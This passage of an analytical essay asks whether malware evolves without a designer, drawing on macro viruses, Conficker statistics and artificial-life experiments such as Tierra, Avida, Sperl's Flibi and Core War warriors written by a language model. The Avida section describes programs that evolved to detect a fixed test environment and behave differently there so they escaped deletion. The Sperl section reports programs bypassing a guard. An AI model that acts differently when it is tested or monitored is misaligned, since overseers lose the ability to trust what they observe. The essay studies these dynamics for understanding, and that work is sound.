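Programmers made, or very probably made, all the changes to malware described so far. The macro viruses of the 1990s are better evidence for the alternative, because many of their variants arose by accident while people were using Microsoft Word.

A macro is a small program stored in a document, or in the template that Word loads each time it starts. Some macros run automatically when somebody opens, saves or closes a document. A macro virus is a set of macros that copies itself from an infected document to the template, and from the template to other documents.

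### How macro viruses survived damage

In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, Chess compares a virus in machine code (the numerical instructions that a processor runs directly) to an eggshell, and a macro virus to a lump of clay. Machine-code viruses are usually short, and almost every byte matters, so a random change tends to stop them from copying themselves. The Frodo virus is one exception. It has a bug that occasionally damages its code, but only in the payload, the part of a virus that does something other than copying. Frodo's payload rarely runs, so the virus goes on spreading.

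Macros tolerate much more damage. They often contain comments, and damage to these doesn't change what the program does. Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, adds that Word's macro language, WordBasic, lets a program skip a faulty line and carry on. Virus writers also tended to paste the same copying code into several macros, so a virus could lose one and still spread. Bontchev attributes this to laziness, so apparently nobody had planned it as a defence.

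The Npad virus had about 100 lines, roughly half of them payload that rarely ran. Chess attributes virtually all of the more than 70 Npad variants to simple corruption. Later copies inherited the damage, so Npad's variation was blind and heritable. But there is no sign that any of the variants spread better than the original, and most of the changes probably made no difference.

### Losing macros and picking up others

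Some viruses lost macros through their own bugs. *Macro Viruses* (Muttik, 1999) gives the example of a virus with three macros, AutoOpen, FileSave and FileSaveAs. It copies all three when a user opens a document, but only AutoOpen and FileSaveAs when the user chooses Save As. If those two can still copy themselves, a smaller virus begins to spread. Antivirus researchers called this devolving.

The Rapi virus originally put seven macros in each document. When somebody used the ordinary Save command, the virus failed to copy some of them, and further copying soon reduced the set to three, which was stable. This smaller form could become common without being any better at copying. Suppose a tenth of the copies made by the full virus lose macros, lost macros never return, and both forms copy equally fast. After 20 rounds of copying, the full virus would make up only 12% of the population, even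 without selection.

Rapi may have lost a defence. One of the missing macros replaced the Word command that lists a document's macros. In another virus, CAP, an empty macro with the same name blocked that command to help hide the virus. If Rapi's macro did this too, the stable form was easier to find without it.

Antivirus programs also caused losses. The Dzt virus had two macros, each able to spread alone. If Dzt infected a computer that already had an older virus, Concept, one of Dzt's macros overwrote a Concept macro with the same name. A scanner that recognised only Concept would then delete every macro with a name that Concept used. This removed half of Dzt and left the other half as a new virus, Dzt.B. Bontchev found that many scanners on the market did this. Dzt.B survived the scan, but it was no better hidden from these scanners than the full Dzt, which they did not recognise either.

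Viruses also picked up macros, because they usually copied them by name. If one of a virus's macros was missing and the user had a macro with the same name, the virus copied the user's macro to other computers instead. Researchers called this snatching. Chess reports that some variants of the Showoff virus contain a macro originally from Rapi. Muttik mentions many viruses that had combined with ScanProt, a set of macros Microsoft issued to combat Concept. The Cebu virus copied every macro in a document, so one of Bontchev's customers, who had installed ScanProt to remove it, ended up with Microsoft's antivirus macros in documents everywhere.

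When a macro virus picks up a macro from an unrelated program, the macro is already complete, and Word runs it whenever the user gives the matching command. Working code from an unrelated program is therefore much weaker evidence that a programmer added it in a macro virus than in Conficker.

Whole viruses could also combine. Muttik describes how two viruses in the same Office 97 document could either spread together or stop each other from working. A virus that infects program files could also infect a worm's file and travel with it. Such a hybrid might have more defences than either program alone, but each defence would still have come from its original author.

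### A virus translated by Office 97

Word 97 could not run macros written in WordBasic, so Microsoft included a converter that automatically translated them into a new language. It also added a filter to stop the converter from translating common viruses, but it had distributed tens of thousands of copies of a test version of Office 97 that lacked a working filter. *The Macro Virus infestation is slowly spreading to the latest version*, an article from the time, suggests that somebody used the test version to open and save a document infected with the Wazzu virus. The translated virus then spread around the world. In February 1997, an infected document turned up on Microsoft's website.

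The translation also hid Wazzu from existing scanners. Bontchev explains in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* that the old and new forms of a translated virus have nothing in common as stored data, so a scanner's description of one does not match the other. Antivirus companies took months to produce scanners that could read Word 97 documents.

Of all these accidents, Wazzu's translation comes closest to meeting the conditions for selection. The new form copied itself, its copies inherited the new language, and it could spread in Word 97, where the original could not run. But the translated virus still worked because Microsoft's programmers had designed the converter to keep people's macros working. The change was therefore directed, although nobody meant it to help a virus.

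Such translations were also rare. By July 1998 Bontchev knew of 2,143 WordBasic viruses, of which only 94 had a known translation. People had translated some of those 94 deliberately, because the originals were encrypted and their automatic translations could not spread. A Microsoft update then stopped translated viruses from spreading in Word 97.

### Whether accidents improved a defence

Any change to the part of a virus that a scanner checks, whether deliberate or accidental, can hide the virus. Chess's example is the Johnny virus, which includes a macro containing only a comment from its author. If a user finds this macro suspicious and deletes it, the virus still works, but scanners that look for the macro may miss the virus. Even a scanner that detects an altered virus may be unable to remove it safely. The user then has to send a sample to the scanner's makers and wait.

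CAP is the clearest case of an accident that helped a widespread virus. A 14-year-old in Venezuela wrote it, and it spread around the world within weeks. The author had tried to stop it from snatching macros but failed because of a quirk in Word. CAP's set of macros therefore varied from one computer to another, partly by design and partly by accident, and for months most antivirus products could not handle it properly. Bontchev lists this delay among the reasons for CAP's success. Every copy could snatch macros from the start, so selection did not produce this ability.

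| | Accident | Evidence that the altered form spread better | Effect on defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Npad** | Random damage | None | None known |
| **Rapi** | Lost macros through its own bug | None | May have lost a way of hiding |
| **Dzt** | A scanner deleted one of its two macros | None | None against that scanner |
| **Showoff** | Picked up a macro from Rapi | None | None known |
| **CAP** | Picked up macros from its surroundings | None for any particular form | Harder for scanners to handle |
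| **Wazzu** | Office 97 translated it | It could spread in Word 97 | Existing scanners did not recognise it |

Chess also describes how selection could favour an accident. In a hypothetical example, a virus displays a silly message whenever somebody closes a document in March, so people notice the virus and remove it. If a harmless macro with the same name had overwritten the message macro in one copy, that copy would survive March and leave more descendants. Blind variation and unsupervised selection would then have produced concealment. However, Chess expected accidents to matter much less than viruses that people wrote on purpose.

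Even in this example, the virus becomes harder to notice only by losing something. The recorded accidents removed, damaged, replaced or translated parts that somebody had already written, and none created a new mechanism, such as one that blocks security updates.

### Conficker after its controllers left

Conficker can show what happens to a worm when nobody is rewriting it. iTnews' *Killing Conficker, 1000 days on* dates its apparent abandonment to some time after April 2009. The worm kept infecting computers, so copies still differed in how well they spread and how long they lasted. But nobody was releasing new versions, so any new trait would have had to arise by accident.

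Counts of infected machines are hard to compare. Most come from sinkholes, which record internet addresses, and a machine may use several addresses in a week or share one with other machines. Shin, Gu and colleagues (2011), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker*, counted addresses over eight days, and Sargent, Czyz and colleagues, in *On The Power and Limitations of Detecting Network Filtering via Passive Observation*, used a list collected over a week. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, averaged hourly address counts, which misses many machines but is better for following a trend.

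Other researchers used network telescopes, blocks of unused addresses where they record whatever traffic arrives. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, compared the telescope with the sinkhole for one day in January 2009. The sinkhole recorded 1.51 million addresses and the telescope 1.27 million, but only about 581,000 appeared in both. Each method evidently missed many machines, although some of the telescope's traffic came from other malware.

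Irwin's *A Network Telescope perspective of the Conficker outbreak* cites a count by Shadowserver, an organisation that tracks botnets. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* gives a later estimate by the Conficker Working Group. The most recent figures, from the antivirus companies Trend Micro and BitDefender, are counts of detections rather than infected machines. Two of these figures appear in the Dark Reading article *Conficker* and in *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*.

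| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25 January 2009** | 1.51 million | Addresses in one day | Aben |
| **Late 2009** | Over 7 million | Infected machines | Irwin |
| **1–8 January 2010** | 24.9 million | Addresses in eight days | Shin and colleagues |
| **14–20 January 2011** | 17.5 million | Addresses in a week | Sargent and colleagues |
| **2012** | 2.56 million | Detections in a year | Trend Micro |
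| **2014** | Nearly 1 million | Infected machines | Asghari and colleagues |
| **2015** | Over 600,000 | Addresses | Graham Cluley |
| **2017** | 330,000 | Detections in part of a year | *Conficker* |
| **About 2020** | Up to 150,000 | Detections in a month | *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* |

Asghari and colleagues studied sinkhole records from 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, more than a year after the controllers had apparently left. The researchers then described the decline as

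$$\text{infections}(t)=H\,e^{-\gamma(t-t_P)}$$

where H is the number of infections at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median value of γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by about 37% a year.

Infections fell at a roughly constant percentage rate, and the equation fitted every country well. If better-defended copies had been taking over, the worm would have become harder to remove and the decline would probably have slowed. The later estimate of 600,000 addresses is also close to the number expected at this rate. Trend Micro's detections leveled off at around 300,000 a year from 2015, but old computers that nobody updates could explain that without any change in the worm.

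After Conficker's authors abandoned it, selection favoured its less well-defended variants. SPAMfighter, citing Shadowserver's data, reports that infections with A and B were rising while those with C, which could not infect new machines, were falling. Once nobody was turning B machines into C machines, C could not replace the machines that owners cleaned or threw away.

None of these studies reports a new trait, but most could easily have missed one. A sinkhole records that a machine has asked for an update, so it would not show that a copy blocked an extra website, and it would miss any copy that had stopped looking up domain names. Such a copy would have lost nothing useful, because no controllers were left to reach. Even so, Conficker machines at about 120 million addresses were still contacting the sinkhole in 2013.

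Conficker also had opportunities to merge with other malware. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the addresses with GameOver Zeus infections in late 2014 also had Conficker infections, or 6% when they compared the records day by day. The two programs must often have been on the same machine. Unlike macro viruses, however, neither was built to copy parts by name, so sharing a machine was much less likely to produce a hybrid.

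If somebody supplies new malware, a worm can come back to spread it long after a takedown. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports that Retadup, whose infrastructure police seized in 2019, is now spreading a new version of CoffeeLoader, a separate malicious program.

### The scanning fault as a test

Conficker's faulty random number generator is a better test than the sinkhole records, because outsiders could have seen if any copy had lost the fault. Irwin attributes the fault to the generator producing 15 random binary digits where the worm needs 16. An internet address has four parts, each from 0 to 255, and the fault keeps the second and fourth parts of Conficker's random targets below 128. The worm's random scanning can therefore reach only a quarter of all addresses.

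In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Friedl (2002) described the same fault in an earlier worm and traced it to a standard function for generating random numbers. Conficker's programmers could have made the same mistake by using that function, without copying the earlier worm.

A corrected copy would not necessarily spread faster at first. It would send the same number of probes, each with about the same chance of finding a vulnerable machine. Its advantage would come later, when most of the vulnerable machines within reach of ordinary copies were already infected. Let s be the proportion of vulnerable machines still uninfected in the reachable quarter, and u the proportion elsewhere. An ordinary copy finds new victims at a rate proportional to s, and a corrected copy at a rate proportional to

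$$\frac{s+3u}{4}$$

If s is 0.2 and u is 0.6, the corrected copy finds new victims two and a half times as fast.

Some evidence suggests that the reachable quarter filled up first. Aben found that in the first hours of the outbreak, over 70% of the new addresses scanning the telescope were in that quarter, compared with about 25% beforehand. Irwin's figures up to September 2009 imply that about 41% of some four million scanning addresses were there, making infections about twice as dense as in the rest of the internet, where machines could still catch the worm from USB drives or local networks. The comparison is rough because machines change addresses, but it suggests that a corrected copy should have had an advantage.

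Irwin's telescope covered 256 neighbouring addresses, and ordinary copies could reach only the lower half. The upper half received nearly a hundred times less traffic. Ordinary copies concentrate their random probes on a quarter of all addresses, so each address within reach gets four times as many as it would if the probes were spread evenly. If corrected copies sent a fraction f of all random probes, the ratio of traffic in the upper half to traffic in the lower half would be

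$$\frac{f}{4-3f}$$

A ratio of one to a hundred gives an f of about 4%. The true figure was probably much lower, because other malware also scans the upper half.

In their analysis of traffic from January 2011, Sargent and colleagues still assumed without testing that all copies had the fault, so the evidence from after the controllers left is limited. The fault's survival before then is also little evidence about selection, because the worm's authors had not corrected it either and may never have noticed it. A programmer who noticed the fault could have fixed it easily, whereas a random error would probably have had to add or rearrange several instructions at once to fix it.

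### Exact copying and brittle code

Conficker's copying produced very little variation that selection could act on. According to SRI International, each newly infected machine downloads a complete copy of the worm's file from the machine that infected it. Internet connections check for transmission errors, so nearly every copy is identical. An undetected error will usually break the program, and packing makes this more likely because one wrong digit can garble much of the unpacked code.

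The expected number of helpful variants is

$$N\times e\times w\times b$$

where N is the number of copies made, e is the chance of an error in each, w is the chance that an altered copy still works, and b is the chance that a working change helps it spread. Suppose that a worm makes 100 million copies, that one in a million contains an error, that 1% of the altered copies work, and that one in a thousand of those spreads better. The worm would produce 100 altered copies, of which one would work, and there would be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was an improvement.

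A macro virus could produce many more working variants from far fewer copies. If damage occurred in one copy in a thousand and half of the damaged copies still worked, 100,000 copies would include 50 working variants. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how Npad could produce dozens of variants while Conficker, with millions of infections, might produce none.

More variants would not be enough if the changes were too crude to produce anything new. Macro viruses changed mostly by losing or swapping whole macros, or through damage to parts they did not need. Chess contrasts them with the programs in Tierra, Ray's artificial world. Ray made Tierra's language less brittle so that programs could survive detailed changes to their code.

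## Experiments in which programs evolved without a designer

Macro viruses varied a great deal by accident, but no recorded accident produced a new defence, and Conficker hardly varied at all. New defences might arise under more favourable conditions, and researchers have tested this in artificial worlds where programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for space.

### Parasites and resistant hosts in Tierra

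*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Ray used a simulation partly because real machine code is brittle and partly for safety. Tierra's programs are only data outside the simulation, while programs that evolved on real computers might become viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate.

Each instruction in Tierra's language consists of five binary digits, and all 32 combinations are valid, so changing one digit always gives another instruction that the computer can run. Ray estimated that some versions of Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, have about 100 billion possible instructions, because their instructions include numbers such as memory addresses. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers. To jump to another part of its code, a program searches the nearby memory for a matching pattern,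 so the jump still works if the code has moved.

Ray wrote one program, the ancestor, which has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then starts to run. A program can write only in its own blocks of memory, but it can read and run other programs' code.

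Tierra introduces the copying errors. At its usual settings, one digit changes for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's copies contain an error. Digits also change occasionally throughout the memory. The memory holds 60,000 instructions, and when it is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, roughly from oldest to youngest. Programs that cause errors move closer to deletion, and programs that successfully carry out certain difficult instructions move further away.

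Ray did not score the programs, but the settings influenced the outcome by determining whether small or large programs got more processor time for their size. Parasites and defences both appeared, although there were no rules about either.

One kind of parasite arose from a one-digit change. The pattern at the start of the ancestor's copying routine differs by one digit from the pattern at the ancestor's end. If an error makes them the same, the program's search for its own end stops at the copying routine, and it calculates its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring has only those 45 instructions and no copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but near a complete program its search for the missing routine finds the neighbour's, which it runs. Ray found that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They never wiped out their hosts in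 these trials, because when hosts became scarce the parasites' searches failed, the resulting errors moved them towards deletion, and the hosts recovered.

Some hosts with 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it copied itself for a while and then died out, though it could coexist indefinitely with the ancestor. Resistant hosts sometimes dominated a population for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing. Ray also tested 15 parasites with 51 instructions against a resistant host. Fourteen failed, but one somehow overcame the resistance and persisted. Ray's later web page *immunity* describes hosts and parasites gaining the advantage in turn.

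Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, benefited from being attacked. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returns to the parasite, and the parasite's processor begins copying the hyper-parasite instead. The hyper-parasite can then produce two offspring at once, one with each processor (Ray, 1996). In the 1991 experiments, hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

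These defences came from blind variation and unsupervised selection. They also have some bearing on convergence, because although every run started from the same ancestor, that ancestor was not a parasite, so parasitism must have evolved afresh each time it appeared. The defences protected hosts from competitors, as Mirai's removal of rival malware protects Mirai, but not from the reaper, Tierra's closest equivalent to an antivirus program.

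### Programs that stopped copying under test

A case from Avida, a later system, does involve escape from removal. Avida's programs also copy themselves with errors, but each has its own memory and runs faster if it performs certain calculations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes the case, which arose when Charles Ofria used Avida to study how programs cope with frequent mutations.

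To separate this from any improvement in copying speed, Ofria had Avida pause after each mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

The test environment gave the programs the same inputs every time. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test with a score of zero and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

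This behaviour was evasion in the sense that it spread because it prevented removal. Mutations occurred at random, regardless of the test. Most mutants that copied faster also did so during the test and were removed. A mutant that copied faster only when the test inputs were absent survived, and its descendants inherited this behaviour. Avida's programs already used inputs in their calculations, so making their copying depend on inputs may have taken only a small change. This process does not require a program to represent the test or to have a goal of avoiding deletion.

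Ofria's case is an example of blind variation and unsupervised selection, even though a person built the hazard. Unlike a breeder, Ofria chose only what to delete, and the trait that spread defeated the purpose of the deletions. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic likewise creates the conditions for resistance without choosing it.

Selection could prepare the programs for the test because their ancestors had undergone it repeatedly, just as selection led trees to drop their leaves before the frost.

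Ofria then varied the inputs so that they matched those in the main population. This helped, which is some confirmation that the fixed inputs had been the cue, but copying rates still rose. The programs now performed the speed-increasing calculations only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. The risk came once, whereas the benefit of faster copying accumulated. If the survivors multiply 10% faster per generation than ordinary programs, and later tests are ignored, the expected number of descendants after n generations, relative to an ordinary program, is

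$$0.5\times 1.1^{n}$$

This exceeds 1 from the eighth generation and is about 59 by the fiftieth. Ofria finally stopped the evasion by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population itself and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The account is a short anecdote that doesn't identify the mutations or say how often the behaviour evolved. But it comes from the researcher who ran the experiment and used the two repairs to test the explanation, which observers of real malware can rarely do. It also shows that behaviour alone is poor evidence of design. Conficker C pauses when it seems to be on an analyst's simulated computer, and an outside observer might struggle to distinguish that from what Avida's programs did.

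### Attempts closer to real malware

Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami argued in *Darwin inside the machines* that real malware had not evolved in this way. As far as they knew, people had engineered all new viruses. Even when malware rewrites its own code, a scanner that recognises its behaviour catches every copy equally well, so no copy has an advantage for selection to act on. They knew of accidents that had hidden viruses from scanners, but saw these as hints of what evolution might do.

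They also explained why ordinary machine code is a poor starting point. Ideally, between 10% and 40% of mutations should do no harm, so that a program can accumulate several changes before one of them proves useful. The machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of its length. If a proportion w of changes is harmless, the chance that a line of descent survives k changes in a row is

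$$w^{k}$$

If a program has a 20% chance of surviving one change, its chance of surviving three is 0.8%. If the chance of surviving one is 0.2%, the chance of surviving three is eight in a billion. The paper suggested that malware might still evolve if it changed in larger, working pieces. The argument was theoretical, with no experiment and no fitness measure, although antivirus programs were expected to do the selecting.

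Sperl (2011), in *Taking the redpill*, tried to make programs on Windows more tolerant of mutation. Sperl added a layer that translated a program's stored code into the machine code that runs, and several stored codes translated to the same instruction. The genetic code has similar redundancy, which is why many mutations in DNA have no effect. The programs copied themselves within one folder on a test computer, and Sperl built random changes into the copying because copying on Windows would not have produced them.

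Nobody scored these programs. They competed for processor time and disk space, but Sperl described natural selection as nearly absent. Separate guard programs kept the experiment going by closing programs that had crashed or were running in endless loops.

In the first long run, all the surviving programs were identical. A mutation had disabled the part of the code that produced mutations. Programs with this change left intact offspring, while the others kept producing broken ones, so the unchanging programs took over. Selection had clearly favoured a protective trait, though the trait protected offspring from Sperl's own mutation routine. The trait also ended the evolution that Sperl wanted to study, so Sperl added another guard that deleted identical programs.

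A later experiment produced a result closer to the Avida case. Sperl (2011), in *Imitation of Life*, reports that after about seven and a half hours, a mutation allowed some programs to largely bypass the guard against identical copies. Sperl saw this as a sign that such programs could escape control very quickly. That may be right, but Sperl had not analysed the altered code, so the cause is unknown. The guard may have had a weakness that several different changes could expose. Ofria could change the test and see whether the behaviour changed too, but Sperl's experiment had no such check.

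In another experiment, Sperl gave the programs a large stretch of random code that did not run. Mutations switched on parts of it, up to 33 instructions long, without harming the programs. The programs had become more tolerant of change, but none of the activated code did anything useful.

Sperl estimated that the new code was about four times as robust as ordinary machine code, with about 42% of mutations harmless compared with 12%. The 42% figure depends on a baseline that the paper gives as 0.062 in one place and 0.092 in another. With the lower baseline, the figure would be 63%, making the new code more than five times as robust. The 12% estimate for ordinary code is based on only ten mutations and is far higher than the fraction of a percent reported in *Darwin inside the machines*. The new code is plausibly more robust, but how much more is very uncertain.

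Antivirus companies treated Sperl's program as a virus and called it Flibi. Ferrie (2011) wrote in *Flibi night* that it "attempts to evolve new behaviours in order to evade detection". But Sperl's experiments used guards instead of antivirus products, so they did not show that Flibi could evolve to evade such products.

In *Evolvable Malware*, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) described each of 15 variants of Bagle, a worm that spread by email, as a list of 14 features, including the date on which the worm stops, the text of its emails and the security programs it shuts down. A computer then generated new lists by mixing and randomly changing the entries. The researchers chose the fitness measure, scoring each list by how closely it resembled known Bagle variants in a training set. They held back other variants to test whether the search would produce those too.

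The search produced lists that matched some of the variants kept aside. These matches are less surprising because the researchers drew the entries from a library that apparently covered the whole Bagle family. The library also included the ability to shut down antivirus programs, because Bagle's creators had already written it. The search could therefore only combine existing defences.

Noreen and colleagues also turned some of the lists into files and scanned them. Symantec's product did not detect 58.9% of the files in one test, while AVG's detected about 99% in another. The undetected files are weak evidence of evasion, because the researchers had not run them and some may have been broken, leaving nothing harmful to detect. The fitness measure also gave the highest scores to lists that resembled a worm antivirus companies already knew, so if anything it selected against evasion.

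### Programs that arose from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that somebody wrote, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that start with random characters. The usual "soup" contains 131,072 programs of 64 characters each, in a very simple programming language. In each round the computer joins random pairs of programs end to end, runs the combined code and separates the two halves. A program can overwrite itself or its partner while it runs. The researchers neither score the programs nor copy them.

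Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They were seldom present from the start, since they had taken over only three of 1,000 runs after 128 rounds. Planting one working self-copier raised that share to 22%. About half of the runs still produced self-copiers with no random mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings. Most of the variation came from the programs rewriting one another.

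Two results resemble self-protection. In one run, the first self-copier could not tolerate zeros in the code around it. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a different family of self-copiers took over, presumably because it could tolerate them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced individual characters through this run, so the order of events is well documented.

The other result comes from a soup with one long strip of memory, where the computer can start running code at any point. Starting in the middle of a self-copier usually causes an error. The self-copiers that emerged tended to have a long stretch of idle code followed by a short stretch that did the copying. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the idle code was likely an advantage because it made the computer less likely to start in the wrong place, even though longer programs left fewer copies. If they are right, selection produced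 a protective trait in code that nobody had written. However, the hazard was an accidental feature of the environment, and no opponent was trying to remove the programs.

Not every language produced self-copiers. In one version of Forth, a single character can be a self-copier, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In the language SUBLEQ, the shortest self-copier that the researchers could write had 60 characters. They designed a variant in which 25 were enough, but no self-copiers arose in either, even after billions of executions. A particular sequence of 25 characters, each with 256 possible values, would turn up by chance about once in 10<sup>60</sup> attempts. When the researchers planted a self-copier by hand, it often spread through the soup, so the difficulty was in producing the first one.

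*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) added mathematical problems to such a soup. Programs that solved their local problem interacted with others more often, but the system never copied them. Self-copying and problem-solving consistently emerged together over a million rounds. The researchers chose the problems, and therefore defined success, but the programs had to evolve their own way to copy themselves. A soup that rewarded concealment in the same way might produce concealment, though the researchers did not test this.

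### Core War and language models

In Core War, programs called warriors compete for control of a simulated computer, usually with 8,000 memory cells. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running, so self-protection is part of the game. Earlier researchers had bred warriors using random mutations, but mostly succeeded only in small memories, because many changes to Redcode, the language warriors are written in, break the program.

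Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and alter the warriors. The researchers instructed it to make changes that could improve performance. In each round, the search looked for a new warrior that could defeat the winners of previous rounds. The researchers set the fitness measure:

$$F_i=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

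Here N is the number of warriors, T is the number of time steps, and A is 1 while a warrior is running and 0 after it has stopped. The warriors still running at each step share the points for that step. If two warriors fight and one stops halfway, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

The search usually found a warrior that could beat a single given opponent, but on average each of these warriors could defeat or tie only 27.9% of a collection of human-written warriors. The warriors became more general over many rounds against a growing set of opponents.

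Kumar and colleagues ran the search 96 times, each from a different human-written warrior, and recorded how the winners performed against 317 human-written opponents. These performance profiles grew more similar from round to round, but the winners' code did not, judging by numerical summaries of its text. This looks like convergent evolution, but the effect was weak. The researchers could detect it only by combining many runs, and they estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

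Selection against similar opponents is a better explanation of the convergence than the habits of the language model, which was the same in all 96 runs. Those habits would probably have made the code more alike as well. The model also had little skill to begin with, since a warrior it wrote without any search defeated only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average.

The most successful warriors tended to run many processes at once, which protected them through redundancy because an opponent had to stop every process. Kumar and colleagues found this by averaging scores from different battles, which they admit is only a rough guide, and they did not show that the 96 runs converged on this trait in particular. Even if the runs had, the convergence would not have been agentless, because the researchers rewarded survival and the language model made its changes when asked to improve the programs.

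The six kinds of experiment differ in how much people contributed:

| | Starting code | Source of changes | What determined which programs spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tierra** | Ray's ancestor | Random errors | Copying success, with deletion by the reaper |
| **Avida** | A hand-written ancestor | Random errors | Copying success, rewards for calculations and Ofria's test |
| **Sperl's programs** | Sperl's ancestor | Random errors that Sperl built in | Copying success, with deletion by Sperl's guards |
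| **Bagle search** | Features of real variants | Random mixing and changes | Resemblance to known variants |
| **Program soups** | Random characters | Programs overwriting one another, usually with random errors | Copying success, and in one study rewards for solving problems |
| **Core War** | Human-written warriors | A language model | A score for survival |

### Why ordinary computers are different

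Brittle machine code is only part of the reason that worms have not evolved as Tierra's programs did. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also obtained self-copying programs in the machine code of two real 1970s processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. Such programs can therefore emerge in real machine code, at least in a simulation where they can be short and can write directly over their neighbours.

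A worm has a much harder task than a program in a system such as Tierra. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that a program in such a system copies only its own description, because the means of producing a new program are part of the world's "laws of physics". Windows supplies the means to run a file but doesn't deliver it to another computer. Each copy of Conficker had to find a vulnerable machine, exploit a particular flaw and transfer a complete program. A mutation that broke any of these steps would end that line of descent unless the worm had another way to spread.

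Ordinary operating systems also keep programs apart. A parasite in Tierra can run its neighbour's copying routine because all the code in memory is open to it. Windows normally gives each program its own memory, so malware has to get around this separation to use another program's code. Losing the copying routine gave rise to parasites in Tierra, but it would usually leave a worm unable to spread.

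Tierra's reaper deletes programs to make room, so some always remain, whereas antivirus companies try to remove every copy. Like Ofria, the companies change their methods when something gets through. A line of programs would have to produce a useful variant before the companies wiped it out.

Time may be less of an obstacle. *Darwin inside the machines* cites an experiment in which bacteria evolved the ability to feed on a new substance after about 31,500 generations, and estimates that computer viruses could go through that many in weeks. But more generations help only if some of the copies differ and still work. Ordinary computers already provide strong selection because antivirus scans, like Ofria's test, recur and delete whatever they catch. Variants that still work are much scarcer, and Ray and Sperl both had to redesign the code and add the errors themselves to get them.

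## Selection among versions written by people and by language models

Accidental changes to real worms almost never left a working program, so selection had few variants to act on. Programmers can write new versions that work. Antivirus products delete some of these, and other programmers copy the ones still spreading. Although programmers make the changes deliberately, nobody decides exactly which versions will last.

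### Authors who copy what survived

Suppose that a tenth of the versions in a malware family use a packing tool that scanners handle badly, and that their authors picked it only because it was free. If 60% of these versions last long enough for other people to copy them, compared with 20% of the rest, the tool's share will rise to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90% over four rounds of copying. Most of the family will then have a defence that no author adopted as a defence. This requires authors to copy a version without asking why it lasted. Flaws copied into other programs along with Mydoom's code suggest that some authors do.

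The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations, separates selection from the authors' own changes:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies people make of a version, and Δz is the difference in z between a copy and its original. The first term measures selection and the second measures changes made in copying. Suppose one version shuts down 10 security products and another shuts down 20. People copy the second version three times as often, and they make every copy shut down eight more products than its original. The average rises from 15 to 25.5. Selection accounts for 2.5 of that increase and the added products account for 8.

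Conficker's website blocking is an extreme case. SRI found none in variant A, so copies of A did not differ in this trait and the equation's first term was zero. Selection among those copies therefore did not build variant B's list of blocked sites, and the whole list counts in the second term. The equation can't show who or what made the change, because a copying error would also count in the second term.

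In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite Charles Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which a breeder has a result in mind, and unconscious selection, in which people keep the plants or animals they like and gradually change the breed without intending to. Programmers who copy whatever malware has lasted are doing something closer to unconscious selection. Boudry and Friederich also mention breeders who irradiate crops to cause random mutations and then pick the useful plants. Malware differs from these crops because people direct its variation and do only some of the selecting.

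Antivirus companies do the rest of the selecting. Most breeders choose what to keep, but the versions that survive antivirus companies are the ones they fail to recognise. Weeding can have the same effect. Farmers in Asia have long weeded rice fields by hand, and one kind of barnyard grass has come to look so much like young rice that weeders miss it. Malware authors, unlike the grass, can run a scanner to find out what it detects.

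Malware development resembles cultural evolution more closely than biological evolution. A plant gets its genes from one or two parents, but a programmer can combine code from several malware families and a public toolkit. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection explains less when lineages mix in this way and when new versions differ from old ones by large, planned steps. They also distinguish traditions that people copy without much thought from traditions that people deliberately improve. Malware includes both kinds, such as botnet code that buyers run without understanding it and Conficker's deliberate use of new cryptography.

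### Changing form at random

Polymorphic malware, such as the 1260 virus and Beebone, is harder to classify. It keeps changing its appearance but not its behaviour, for example by scrambling its code with a new random key. Somebody wrote the routine that makes these changes to defeat scanners, but the routine has no information about which forms a scanner will recognise.

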